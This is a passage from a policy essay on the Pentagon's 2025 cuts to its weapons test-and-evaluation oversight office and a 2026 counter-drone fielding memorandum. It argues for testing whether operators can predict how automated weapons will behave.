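Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the cuts on 27 May. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed delivery of the best systems to troops. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Defense One's *Hegseth halves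 staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a smaller cut, from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, apparently because it counted people instead of authorised positions.

Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in areas they did not know well. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

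Those employees had an interest in defending their office, but other evidence suggests that it can oversee less. In August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked Hegseth in a letter to reverse the cuts. They wrote that the office's oversight had fallen from 265 programmes to 173 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

Former officials disagreed about how much the cuts matter. Some told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, thought the cuts could speed up fielding but would endanger independent oversight.

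GAO did not examine whether the cuts affected tests of operators' beliefs, but there are two reasons to think they did. The manual's rule on prediction is so loose that a proper measurement depends on someone insisting on it, and fewer people are now available to do so. Hegseth's order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had worked on measuring operators' trust and awareness.

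Even a well-staffed office would not guarantee good tests. The office existed throughout the years when, by Hawley's account, the Army failed to act on the incidents in Patriot's tests. The directive's testing rules also apply to every weapon, so the services must still test those that have left the office's oversight list, but they now largely judge their own results.

Military Times reports that in February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's faster acquisition path, known as the middle tier. Staff at the oversight office worried that the services could use this path to avoid operational tests.

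By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter, so the public has little chance of learning whether testers apply the rule on prediction. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

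### Counter-drone weapons and the case for speed

The argument for fielding weapons quickly is strongest for those that shoot down or jam drones. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up their approval. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, a military service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Officials must use another service's existing test results, and must grant interim approval when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable.

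The memorandum also requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November that mainly changed how lawyers coordinate their reviews. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

Under the memorandum, delivery succeeds only when operators can use the weapon lawfully and safely, which requires the right people, policies, permissions and training. Training is therefore part of delivery, but a crew can complete it and still hold a false belief about the weapon.

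A ban on repeat reviews makes more sense for hardware than for operators' understanding. If the Army has shown that a jammer does not explode or overheat, the Air Force learns little by showing it again. But Army crews who correctly predict what a counter-drone gun will do may have had a month's training, while the guards at an air base may get two days, so the Army's results may not apply to them. The memorandum's effect would depend on whether officials count a different crew, or an update that changes the weapon's default behaviour, as a material change.

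Delaying a weapon to test its operators can lead to more deaths than the testing prevents. Suppose a new defence would save one life a month, but false beliefs among its crews would cause one death every 20 months. If the weapon is held back for two weeks to test the crews, half a life is lost on average. If the test then halves the deaths from false beliefs, it takes 20 months to make up for the delay. A commander whose base is under attack could reasonably refuse to wait.

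After a weapon is fielded, crews can learn its everyday behavior through use and engineers can fix its software, as supporters of fast fielding can point out. This works much less well for states the weapon rarely enters, which a crew may not see for years and may first discover through an accident.

Testing crews' beliefs about the weapon need not delay it, because crews have to train on it anyway and the questions take half an hour. An interim approval could let every crew use the weapon immediately in a mode that waits for their consent before firing, and allow automatic fire only for crews that have shown they can predict how the weapon will behave in that mode. However, a crew approving each shot may be too slow against a large group of drones. If such an attack is likely, the commander should have the crews answer the questions about automatic mode first.

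Prediction probes would also help officials explain their doubts. Under the memorandum, anyone who rejects a request for a counter-drone weapon must sign an explanation. An official who writes only that the crews need more training is easy to dismiss. With probe results, the official could write that seven of the 20 operators expected the gun to wait when it would have fired, and the commander would know what is wrong and what the instructors need to teach.
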